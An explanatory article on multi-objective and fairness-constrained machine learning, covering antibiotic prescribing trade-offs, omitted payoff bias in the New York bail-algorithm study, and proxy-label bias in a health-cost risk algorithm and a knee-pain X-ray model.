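# Multi-objective and fairness-constrained learning, and how well it matches the aims of expert decision-makers

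## Background: one training loss and many human aims

In multi-objective learning, engineers judge a machine learning system by more than one measure at a time. In fairness-constrained learning, a closely related approach, they optimize one main measure while limiting how unevenly the system's errors may fall on different groups of people. Both address a mismatch between training, which needs a single number to minimize, and the aims of the doctors, judges and transplant committees who might use the trained system. These experts care about harm, cost, fairness and suffering together, and they rarely have an agreed formula for combining them.

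A general practitioner's choice of antibiotic for a suspected urinary tract infection shows the mismatch on a small scale. The doctor can prescribe a narrow antibiotic, which acts on fewer kinds of bacteria and fails more often, or a broad one, which is more likely to work. But heavy use of broad antibiotics favours resistant bacteria, which makes future infections harder to treat for everyone. A laboratory can grow bacteria from a urine sample to find out which drugs will work. This typically takes two to four days in Denmark, according to *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2019), and the doctor often has to choose before the result arrives.

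### How a system learns from a loss

Most systems for decisions like this one use supervised learning. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, reduce it to the task of predicting y from x. Here x is what the doctor can know at the visit, such as the patient's age, past prescriptions and past test results. The label y is what the laboratory reports days later, say 1 if the narrow drug would work against this infection and 0 if it would not. A training algorithm takes the (x, y) pairs from former patients' records and produces a second algorithm, the predictor, which guesses y from a new patient's x.

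The training algorithm also needs a score for how wrong each guess is, called the loss. A common choice is the square of the gap between guess and truth. If the model gives the narrow drug a 0.8 chance of working and it works, the loss is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. If the drug fails, the loss is 0.8², or 0.64. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, usually in many small steps, to reduce the average loss over the old patients. A flexible model could memorise the old cases, including their noise, so engineers hold back some records from training and check the loss on those.

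Only what is in the loss affects training. If the loss measures only whether the narrow drug works, a million more patient records will make that estimate more precise, but training still won't account for how bad it is to prescribe a broad drug.

### From a prediction to a decision

A prediction that the narrow drug has an 80 percent chance of working is not enough to decide whether to prescribe it. The choice also depends on the value of each combination of decision and outcome, which *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) represents with a payoff function. In the paper's example, a person who sees clouds decides whether to take an umbrella based on both the chance of rain and how much they mind getting wet. The paper contrasts this with a rain dance, where the question is whether the action causes rain at all.

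The antibiotic choice is mostly an umbrella problem, because the prescription does not change which drugs the bacteria already resist. The data are also unusually complete. The laboratory tests each sample against several drugs, including those the doctor did not prescribe, so the records show how every option would have turned out. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) builds on these complete records.

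Suppose the model gives the narrow drug a 0.80 chance of working and the broad drug 0.95. A doctor values a drug that works at 1 and the harm of using the broad drug at c. The broad drug is the better choice when 0.95 − c is greater than 0.80, or when c is below 0.15. A doctor with c = 0.05 prescribes the broad drug and a colleague with c = 0.30 prescribes the narrow one, even though they agree on both probabilities and neither has made a prediction error.

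A policy is a rule that maps the facts of a case to a decision, and it need not involve any learning. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) expresses an American clinical guideline for urinary infections as a policy that chooses whichever of two first-line drugs the patient has neither taken nor shown resistance to in the past 90 days. A learned policy makes the decision using a model's predictions and a payoff function instead of a fixed rule.

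Engineers often write the decision-maker's priorities into the training loss. If missing a pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they give pneumonia cases 99 times the weight in training. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this practice on chest X-rays and on a standard collection of small images. In both, training with a neutral loss and applying the weights to the finished predictions gave better results, even when scored by the weighted measure. For pneumonia, the advantage held in every run and at every stage of training. Their explanation is that heavy weighting inflates all predictions of pneumonia, so a better reading of the X-ray lowers the loss only slightly and training does less to improve the model's reading. These two applications show that putting human priorities into the loss can backfire, but they don't establish a general rule.

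Deployment adds a further difference, because systems that engineers design to predict become policy interventions once institutions use them. Jessica (2025) presents work on such systems with Lydia Liu, Deb Raji, Angela Zhou and others in *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, a post on a statistics blog. In medicine, for example, if doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor forecast, those patients may do poorly as a result, and the forecast then looks right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes that developers should look at changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes before they look at predictive accuracy.

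### The payoff and the missing weights

A decision-maker who cares about several outcomes has a payoff function of the form U(y₁, y₂, ..., yₖ). For the antibiotic, y₁ could be whether the drug works, y₂ whether the doctor avoided a broad drug, y₃ whether the patient escaped side effects, and so on. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

U = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + ... + wₖyₖ

If a system is trained on y₁ alone and a policy picks the drug with the highest predicted y₁, no change in y₂ or y₃ affects the ranking of the drugs. The policy therefore chooses as if w₂, w₃ and all later weights were zero. Leaving side effects out of training has the same effect as deciding they are worth nothing, even if nobody made that decision.

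A weight of zero is also extreme, because it means that the smallest gain in the chance of a cure justifies any amount of broad prescribing. Boominathan and colleagues note that broad drugs tend to be more effective, so such a policy would prescribe them to nearly everyone. The outcomes left out can still improve if they happen to move together with y₁, but nothing protects them when they conflict with it, which is when a decision-maker most needs the weights.

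### Objectives, constraints and the Pareto front

An objective is one measurable aim, such as fewer untreated infections. A constraint is a limit that a policy must respect, such as a cap of 30 percent on broad drugs' share of prescriptions. A fairness constraint limits how much a statistic may differ between groups. For example, it could require the shares of untreated infections among men and among women to be within two percentage points of each other.

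Many objectives rely on a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Boominathan and colleagues want to limit long-run antibiotic resistance in the population, but it cannot be measured from a single prescription. They count broad-spectrum prescriptions instead, marking each drug C = 1 if it is broad and C = 0 if it is narrow.

Scalarisation means combining several objectives into one number. With Y = 1 for a drug that works, Boominathan and colleagues use the reward

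ω·Y + (1 − ω)·(1 − C)

where ω is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much effectiveness counts against avoiding broad drugs. At ω = 1 the second term disappears, which brings back the system trained on one outcome.

Some comparisons need no weights. The table gives four policies with invented figures for 1,000 patients. Lower is better in both numeric columns.

| Policy | Untreated infections | Broad prescriptions | Dominated? |
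|---|---|---|---|
| A. Narrow drug for everyone | 200 | 0 | No |
| B. Broad drug for the 300 patients at highest predicted risk of resistance | 110 | 300 | No |
| C. Broad drug for the 400 oldest patients | 140 | 400 | Yes, by B |
| D. Broad drug for everyone | 50 | 1,000 | No |

Policy C leaves more infections untreated than B and also uses more broad drugs, so no one who cares only about these two things has a reason to choose it over B. In *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, Súkeník and Lampert (2022) say that one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An option that nothing dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the results of all such options form the Pareto front. Here the front consists of the results of A, B and D.

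Choosing among A, B and D requires either weights or a cap. Moving from A to B prevents 90 untreated infections but adds 300 broad prescriptions, or about 3.3 for each infection. Moving from B to D prevents another 60 but adds 700 more prescriptions, or about 11.7 for each infection. A health authority that would accept up to five extra broad prescriptions to prevent one untreated infection should choose B. One that would accept only two should choose A, and one that would accept twenty should choose D. If the authority instead allows at most 350 broad prescriptions, B leaves the fewest infections untreated among the options within that limit.

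Domination is useful when nobody knows the weights, which is usually the case. *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making* describes a payoff with a weight α on treated bacterial infections and a weight β on antibiotic use, both generally unknown. The paper therefore looks for policies that treat as many bacterial infections as doctors did while using fewer antibiotics. Any such policy raises the payoff for every positive α and β. This argument holds as long as no other outcomes matter.

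### How an expert's aims can be richer than a loss

Expert decision-makers often have several aims. A doctor choosing a treatment considers side effects, price and whether the patient will finish the course, as well as whether it will work. Joint-replacement surgery, which Kleinberg and colleagues study, costs roughly 15,000 dollars and involves pain and months of disability. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that judges passing sentence consider remorse and society's sense of just deserts as well as the chance of reoffending. Engineers often train algorithms on outcomes that represent judges' goals poorly. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue from experience in government projects that almost every institutional problem has several objectives. With limited money and staff, the institution must balance precision against equity between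 groups, stability over time, ease of interpretation and cost.

Even a weighted sum that includes every outcome may have the wrong shape, because it adds the same penalty for the thousandth broad prescription as for the first. A health authority might reasonably think that a little broad prescribing does small harm and that a lot does disproportionately more, in which case the penalty should grow faster than the count, perhaps with its square. Targets also make the payoff nonlinear. De Unánue and Sobrino borrow the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. On their account, a system has to beat what the organisation does now, and an organisation with that aim may care a great deal about reaching the target and much less about exceeding it by a wide margin.

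Weights can also depend on the case. An untreated infection is worse for some patients than for others, and Ribers and Ullrich single out pregnant women as particularly vulnerable. When they excluded pregnant women from their proposed policy, the estimated cut in antibiotic use shrank only from 7.42 to 6.81 percent, so the overall result depends little on this group. But an average over all patients cannot be used to determine how much extra weight a pregnant patient's infection deserves.

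Experts also have some limits that they will not trade against anything. Under the guideline's 90-day rule, for example, recent resistance to a drug rules it out, however cheap or convenient it may be. A weighted sum does not reliably enforce such rules. If breaking the limit carries a penalty of 1,000, a gain of 1,001 elsewhere will still outweigh it.

People also care about how a decision is reached. If each patient would get the same drug under two policies, the policies have the same outcomes and so the same U, even if only one comes with reasons that the doctor can explain. This concern has legal weight in the courts. Ludwig and Mullainathan report complaints that defendants cannot examine the "black boxes" that shape their fate, and worries that depersonalised justice compromises due process. An engineer could add "the person received an explanation" as another outcome, but would then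 need a way to measure whether the explanation was good.

Experts also make mistakes, so a gap between an expert and an algorithm does not always reflect the expert's deeper aims. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a finding that Louisiana judges give sentences about 6 percent longer after upset losses by the state university's football team, and nobody would include football results in U. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges had a pretrial release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Some of that difference may reflect different values and some may reflect error, but release rates alone do not separate the two.

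### Three responses

Researchers can try to close the gap by adding objectives. Boominathan and colleagues do this for antibiotics by training a policy for each of many values of ω and letting the practitioner choose among them. This fits De Unánue and Sobrino's view that technical staff should set out the options and their consequences, and the people responsible for the institution should choose.

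A second response is to add constraints, such as a cap on broad prescriptions or a limit on the gap in untreated infections between groups. Constraints suit aims that people find easier to state as a limit than as a weight in the loss, though someone still has to justify where each limit is set.

The remaining approach is to learn the payoff from people. Researchers can ask doctors to choose between pairs of results, such as the rows for B and D in the table, and work out the weights that would explain their answers. They can also infer the weights from prescriptions doctors have already written. Those prescriptions reflect the doctors' mistakes as well as their priorities, so any method that learns from them has to tell the two apart.

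## Comparing an algorithm with experts when an aim is left out

Researchers often compare an algorithm with experts who make the same decisions. When the algorithm does better on the outcome it predicts, the experts may be giving up some of that outcome on purpose to get more of something else they value, rather than making mistakes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) use the term omitted payoff bias for the error of judging an algorithm better than an expert based on one outcome when the expert also cares about others.

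Suppose that judges and an algorithm each jail 1,000 defendants before trial. The algorithm's choices lead to 100 fewer missed court dates, but 40 more people lose their jobs because more of those jailed had steady work. If a lost job is v times as bad as a missed court date, the algorithm's advantage is 100 − 40v, so it does better than the judges when v is below 2.5 and worse when v is above 2.5. A study that records only court dates would show an improvement of 100 whatever the value of v.

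Leaving out an aim matters more for some decisions than for others. Sentencing serves many aims besides preventing reoffending, so an algorithm that predicts reoffending better than judges do is weak evidence that they sentence badly. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law gives judges a much narrower task. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and guilt and punishment play no part. In most American states, the judge's task is to predict whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. In New York, the task is to predict only missed court dates, so a comparison on one outcome is more likely to be fair there than almost anywhere else in criminal justice.

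### The New York bail study

The data cover arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. A judge had to decide on release in 758,027 of these cases. The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for the final version of the paper and worked with the other 554,689. Judges released 73.6 percent of these defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released later failed to appear in court.

The algorithm combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts defendants by a few questions, such as whether they have missed a court date before, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The algorithm uses each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The label y is 1 if a released defendant failed to appear and 0 otherwise. The paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, so its headline claim of about a quarter less crime in New York means about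 a quarter fewer failures to appear.

The judges and the algorithm disagreed most about the defendants with the highest predicted risk. Judges released 48.5 percent of the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear. A judge who thinks jail does great harm could know the risk and accept it, so these releases were not necessarily mistakes.

### Defendants whose behaviour nobody saw

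To compare an algorithm with experts, researchers would like to know what would have happened under different decisions. The antibiotic records show this, but in bail cases researchers can see whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge chose release. *The Selective Labels Problem* names this difficulty, in which the judge's decisions determine which cases have a label.

Researchers can see whether defendants missed court only if the judge released them. They can therefore count the missed court dates that the algorithm would have avoided by jailing some of these defendants, but not those it would have added by releasing people the judge jailed.

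Kleinberg and colleagues therefore began with a comparison that only ever adds people to the jail. It depends on the fact that which judge hears a case is largely an accident of who is working in the courtroom that day. They grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and kept the 577 groups with at least five judges. Within these groups, defendants' characteristics did not vary systematically with the leniency of their judge. The researchers then sorted the judges into fifths by leniency and proceeded as follows:

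1. Take everyone released by the most lenient fifth of judges, who let 82.9 percent of defendants go. All of these people have a recorded outcome.
2. Jail some of them on paper, starting with the highest predicted risk, until the release rate matches that of the next fifth of judges, which is 6.6 percentage points lower.
3. Compare the remaining failures to appear with those under the stricter judges, who saw similar defendants.

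The stricter judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more people, which cut failures to appear by 9.9 percent. Jailing the same number of additional people in order of predicted risk would have cut them by 20.1 percent. The algorithm could also have matched the judges' 9.9 percent cut by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more people.

A high tolerance for risk can't easily explain this. Tolerance affects how many people a judge jails, but a judge who becomes stricter should still start with the riskiest. The stricter judges could have drawn all their extra detainees from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

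The comparison would be misleading if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting warning signs that the records lack. The people they released would then be safer than their records suggest, and a model trained on those people alone would underestimate the risk of defendants released by stricter judges. Kleinberg and colleagues trained such a model, and its predictions for the stricter judges' defendants were about right.

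### The simulated gains

The paper's larger claims come from a simulation that also releases some defendants whom the judges had jailed. The simulation ranks all defendants by predicted risk and jails those with the highest risk first. For defendants whom the judges had jailed, the researchers assumed the same rate of failure to appear as among released defendants with similar records.

If the simulation keeps the judges' release rate, the share of all defendants who fail to appear falls from 11.3 to 8.5 percent, a drop of 24.7 percent. If it instead keeps the failure-to-appear rate at 11.3 percent, the share of defendants in jail falls from 26.4 to 15.4 percent, a drop of about 42 percent. Both results assume that judges would follow every recommendation. The figures are from the February 2017 working paper, which circulated before peer review. Its abstract gives the first drop as 24.8 percent,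 and its text gives the second as both 41.8 and 42.0 percent.

The filled-in outcomes are the weakest part of the comparison. The paper gives the example of a gang tattoo that judges can see and the algorithm cannot. If judges never release young people with such a tattoo, all the released young people are untattooed, and the simulation will assign the tattooed ones the same low risk. To test how much this could matter, Kleinberg and colleagues made a very harsh assumption: everyone whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed would have failed to appear if released. The algorithm still does better than the judges under this assumption, but its gains shrink to 14.4 percent fewer failures to appear or 18.5 percent fewer people in jail, well below the headline figures.

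The New York pattern also appears in national data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties. There, the algorithm predicted either a missed court date or a new arrest, and the corresponding gains were 18.8 and 24.5 percent.

### Do other crimes get worse?

The comparison so far covers only one outcome. New York judges may also worry about violence, whatever the law tells them to consider, and an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by releasing dangerous people who are likely to appear in court. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained separate algorithms on different outcomes and evaluated each algorithm on every outcome at the judges' release rate. The table shows the percentage reduction relative to the judges.

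| Outcome used in training | Failure to appear | Any re-arrest | Re-arrest for violent crime | Re-arrest for murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 24.7 | 11.1 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| Any re-arrest | 15.0 | 17.7 | 30.9 | 40.9 |
| Re-arrest for violent crime | 2.5 | 9.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 |
| Re-arrest for murder, rape or robbery | 3.4 | 8.4 | 42.8 | 57.3 |
| Failure to appear or any re-arrest | 19.5 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 35.1 |

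Every number is a reduction, so each of the five algorithms does better than the judges on all four outcomes, however a judge weighs a missed court date against a robbery. This is because defendants at high risk of one outcome tend to be at high risk of the others. Among released defendants in the riskiest 1 percent for missing court, 4.8 percent were re-arrested for murder, rape or robbery, compared with 1.9 percent of all released defendants.

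None of the five algorithms dominates another, however. Training on failure to appear reduces serious violent crime by 13.3 percent, while training on serious violent crime reduces it by 57.3 percent, from about 1.4 percent of defendants to 0.6. But training on serious violent crime also gives up most of the improvement in court attendance. The choice of label therefore determines which outcome gets priority. New York law supports using the label in the first row of the table, but a resident afraid of violence might well prefer the one in the fourth.

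The re-arrest columns probably overstate the benefit to the public somewhat. If the police jail one robber and someone else commits the robberies instead, the city has as many robberies as before. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it doesn't affect the results for missed court dates.

### Who ends up in jail

Judges might also aim for racial equity, which the algorithm might reduce. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because a criminal record can be correlated with race. Black and Hispanic people made up 82.0 percent of all defendants, 88.9 percent of those jailed under the judges' decisions, and 90.1 percent of those jailed under the algorithm's. Under the algorithm, the Black share of people in jail was somewhat larger and the Hispanic share smaller.

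The researchers then capped how many Black and Hispanic defendants the algorithm could jail. They ranked defendants separately within each racial group and jailed from the top of each list, but stopped adding Black or Hispanic defendants once the group reached its limit. With the limits set at the judges' numbers, the reduction in failures to appear was 24.64 percent, compared with 24.68 percent without caps. A stricter version, in which each group's share of those jailed equals its share of all defendants, reduced failures to appear by 23.0 percent. Using the lower of the two limits for each group brought the minority share of those jailed down to 80.4 percent and reduced failures to appear by 22.7 percent.

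The caps lower the algorithm's performance only slightly, probably because they mostly swap people near the cut-off, whose predicted risks are close together. But they also allow two defendants with the same predicted risk to get different decisions because of their race, a drawback the percentages don't measure. Other fairness constraints would limit other statistics, such as error rates, and could lower performance more.

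Matching the judges is also a weak standard. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite work by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull that attributes around two-thirds of the gap between Black and white release rates to racial discrimination. An algorithm that keeps the jail's racial composition the same may preserve much of that discrimination.

Limited jail space could also give the algorithm an unfair advantage. A judge facing a full jail may have to release people he would rather detain, while an algorithm can ignore the shortage. The results barely changed when Kleinberg and colleagues held the algorithm to the judges' release rate within each borough and three-month period.

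### What the data leave out

A dominance result would settle the argument if the measured outcomes included everything that judges and the public value. But the New York data don't record defendants' jobs or families. A judge may release a mother of small children and jail a childless man who is just as likely to miss court. The law lets the judge consider her family only as evidence of whether she will return, but the judge may weigh the children's welfare anyway. In a study that measures only whether defendants return to court, that decision looks like noise or error.

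Albright (2025), citing earlier studies, reports that detention before trial makes a conviction more likely and reduces formal employment afterwards. An algorithm that selects different people for detention therefore changes who bears those harms.

When the algorithm keeps failures to appear constant, it jails 15.4 percent of defendants, compared with 26.4 percent for the judges. Total job losses would then rise only if each person jailed by the algorithm lost, on average, more than 1.7 times as much work as each person jailed by the judges. That is possible but would require a big difference between the two groups. If the algorithm instead jails as many people as the judges and uses its better predictions to reduce failures to appear, even a small difference in who has a job could increase total job losses.

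It also matters whose priorities the comparison should serve. If New York's legislature wanted judges to consider family only as evidence of risk, then an algorithm that gives family no weight in its own right is closer to the law than a judge who does. So a finding that the algorithm departs from judges' aims would not by itself show that the algorithm is wrong.

### The Philadelphia experiment

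Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on jobs and families, so they tested indirectly whether such aims explain their results. They used an experiment that the criminologists John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson ran in Philadelphia in 1981. Half of the 16 judges in it, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions of re-arrest and other failures. The judges handled 1,920 cases in all.

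Judges who received the guidelines made decisions that agreed with them much more often than the other judges did. They released more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this is inconsistent with the judges having decided correctly before. A judge who had already struck the best balance between risk, family, work and other considerations would have had no reason to decide differently after receiving the guidelines.

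The argument relies on the assumption that judges follow a recommendation only because they learn something from it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) gives reason to doubt this. It uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases. The results are consistent with judges protecting their reputations. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, so the visible mistake does less damage to the judge's reputation. A recommendation may therefore change a judge's decision without changing the judge's estimate of the risk.

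This could also explain what happened in Philadelphia. Judges can more easily defend releasing someone when the guidelines recommend release than when they recommend detention. Concern for their reputation would then be a separate omitted payoff, which defendants and the public have little reason to share.

Even if the Philadelphia judges did learn from the guidelines, they could still have cared about more than risk. A judge who gives weight to family and also misjudges risk will move towards better risk estimates when they become available, and can still give weight to family. The change in behaviour would show that the judges' decisions had room for improvement, but not that the judges gave no weight to unrecorded aims.

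Evidence from New York gives further reason to doubt the inference that judges who follow a tool had been wrong before. During the period of the bail study, judges there already received release recommendations from a six-item checklist, which asks, for example, whether the defendant has a telephone and a local address. The judges gave only modest weight to these recommendations, which explain 18 percent of the variation in case outcomes. By the same reasoning, ignoring the checklist ought to suggest that the judges had good reasons of their own. Kleinberg and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the checklist doesn't predict very well. Among felony defendants, 16 percent of those it does not recommend for release fail to appear, against 11 percent overall. How far judges comply seems to depend on the quality of the tool and the pressure to follow it, as well as on their earlier mistakes.

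Asking judges for predictions tests for error more directly, since a prediction of reoffending leaves no room for mercy or family circumstances. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded their predictions for 960 defendants in 1977 and 1978. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual reoffending 20 years later. That supports the view that judges predict poorly, though these were sentencing decisions and anyone would struggle to forecast two decades ahead.

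The Philadelphia evidence therefore gives some support to the claim that judges had been making mistakes, but judges deferring to a recommendation would produce much the same pattern. A new experiment could better distinguish these explanations by giving some judges only a risk estimate and others the same estimate with a recommendation. To learn about the omitted aims, researchers would also have to track what happened to defendants' jobs and families.

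A similar difficulty arises when judges override an algorithm's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops methods for measuring how these overrides affect the accuracy of decisions, to find out whether judges are adding private information or reintroducing human bias and error. Accuracy is worth measuring, but a judge who overrides the algorithm to keep a parent at home may make decisions less accurate and still achieve what she intended.

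### Why such algorithms are fragile

The New York simulation estimates what a carefully built algorithm could do if judges followed it. Many tools that courts and other agencies have used fell well short. In 2021, Ludwig and Mullainathan wrote that some were no more accurate than the judges they were meant to correct, and that others produced racially disparate results.

Ludwig and Mullainathan blame the failures of algorithms in criminal justice on poor construction, whereas critics often conclude that machine learning does not belong there because nobody can quantify everything that justice requires. They argue that algorithms are fragile, meaning that a few bad design choices can ruin the result. The data usually omit some of the judges' goals and some of the information that judges have, but developers often proceed as if the data were complete. Developers also tend to forget that a human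 makes the final decision, so a tool's effect depends on how judges respond to it. Regulation gives the people who build and buy these tools little incentive to do better.

Both economists were among the bail study's five authors, and the non-profit Criminal Justice Agency supported the building of a New York City algorithm that they discuss. They have an interest in concluding that good design can fix the problems with such algorithms. But the bail study does show how much work good design takes. Most of the effort came after the prediction algorithm was finished, and went into dealing with the missing outcomes and omitted aims. A developer who stopped once the predictions were accurate would have done none of that work.

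Kleinberg and colleagues' strongest argument for optimism is that an algorithm's faults are easier to find and fix than a judge's. The racial caps support this argument. Because the data recorded each defendant's race, the researchers could measure the disparity, change a rule and measure any resulting loss in performance. Without similar data on work and family, they can't yet make such adjustments for those factors, and they say that it would be useful to collect more.

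## Turning cost, need and suffering into training targets

An objective affects training only through a number that someone recorded for each past case. Courts log who appears, so for missed court dates the number is close to the aim. But nobody logs how much care a patient needs or how much they suffer, so developers use a proxy from the records. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) distinguish the ideal target, what the algorithm should predict, from the actual target, the recorded variable it does predict. They use the term label choice bias for the harm that follows when the actual target is a biased proxy for the ideal one.

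They advise organisations to have staff first say what decision they will use the score for and what they would most like to know when making it, and only then look for the recorded variable that comes closest. In one example, a hospital team calls its algorithm a "risk engine" that finds patients who need attention, but the developer's promotional material shows that "risk" means next year's medical bills.

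An accuracy test will not expose a mistake like this, because it compares the algorithm's predictions with the recorded variable. An algorithm that accurately predicts the wrong variable will pass.

### Spending in place of need

The "risk engine" illustration comes from a real case. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients to offer them to. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms, with access to its inputs, its predictions and what later happened to the patients.

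The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and one above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The spending predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Across the range of scores, they also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

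Both findings can be true because Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insured people can still struggle to get transport or time off work, and some distrust doctors or receive worse treatment from them. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

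Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to measure how much this affected selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The second figure, 46.5 percent, is better understood as a measure of how large the gap was. It is often read as what a fairer algorithm would achieve, but the swap used illnesses recorded in the year the score was meant to forecast, and no algorithm would have that information in advance.

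### What a different target changes

A more realistic test is to train new algorithms on other targets. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3 percent. Its middle three columns give these patients' share of the total for all patients.

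| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Moving from the first target to the third nearly doubles the share of selected patients who are Black. A health system that aims to reach the patients with the highest total costs loses about a quarter of the spending it would otherwise have captured. But these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and the third algorithm captures 18.2 percent of avoidable costs, almost as much as the first, which captures 18.7 percent. For a system that aims to prevent emergencies, training on total costs brought little benefit and made selection much less fair.

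Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions and so could correct the scores, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Enrolling patients at random among those with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the spending label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, changing nothing else in the system. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

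The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy for illness. A mild condition adds as much to the count as a severe one, and a condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients have more trouble seeing doctors, the count may understate their illness too, though probably by less than spending does.

### Training on reported pain

Suffering is harder to record than illness because only the patient feels it. One option is to ask patients about it. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses a knee X-ray model that takes this approach, and singles it out because its developers tried to use machine learning to remedy a health disparity instead of only detecting one.

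Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients. Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, developed decades ago in white British populations. Among patients with the same grade, most of the racial gap in pain remains. This seems to suggest that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for instance from stress, but the grades could also miss painful damage in the knee itself.

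A model trained on radiologists' grades would miss whatever the grades miss, so the developers trained theirs on patients' own answers to a questionnaire about knee pain. They used 25,049 X-ray records from 2,877 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, and tested the model on 1,295 other people. Many things in a patient's life affect the answers, but the model receives only the X-ray image, so it can learn only the part of pain that is related to something in the image. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that the developers also trained the model to predict 19 features that radiologists look for, so that it retained the visual knowledge in the grades.

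Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients on the questionnaire. Among patients given the same grade by radiologists, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for 9 percent of the original gap. Among patients given the same score by the model, the gap was 6.1 points, so the model accounted for 43 percent. The model also accounted for more of the gap between income groups (32 percent, compared with 16 percent for the grades) and between education groups (30 percent, compared with 8 percent).

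The model predicted pain better than the grades did even within racial groups, so it did not simply learn to recognise race from the X-ray and predict more pain for Black patients. As a stronger test, the developers retrained the model without any Black patients, so it could not learn a link between signs of race and pain. This version still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for models trained on mixed groups of the same size. Some of that further improvement could come from recognising race, but it could equally come from learning about kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients.

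The choice of target could affect who gets surgery. If surgeons considered knee replacement for patients with both severe pain and a severe score, using the model's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11 to 22 percent. This is speculative, because nobody has tested whether the additional patients would benefit from an operation. The model explains only 16 percent of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10 percent for the grades. Its developers do not know which features of the knee it uses.

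### Months of recovery against years of life

A training target can also represent suffering as a length of time. A new hip or knee relieves pain for the rest of a patient's life, but a patient who dies soon after surgery goes through months of recovery for little relief. In their joint-replacement study, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore used a yes-or-no label for whether the patient died between one and twelve months after the operation. They chose twelve months because earlier research found substantial disability at six months and improvement by twelve. They left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself may have caused.

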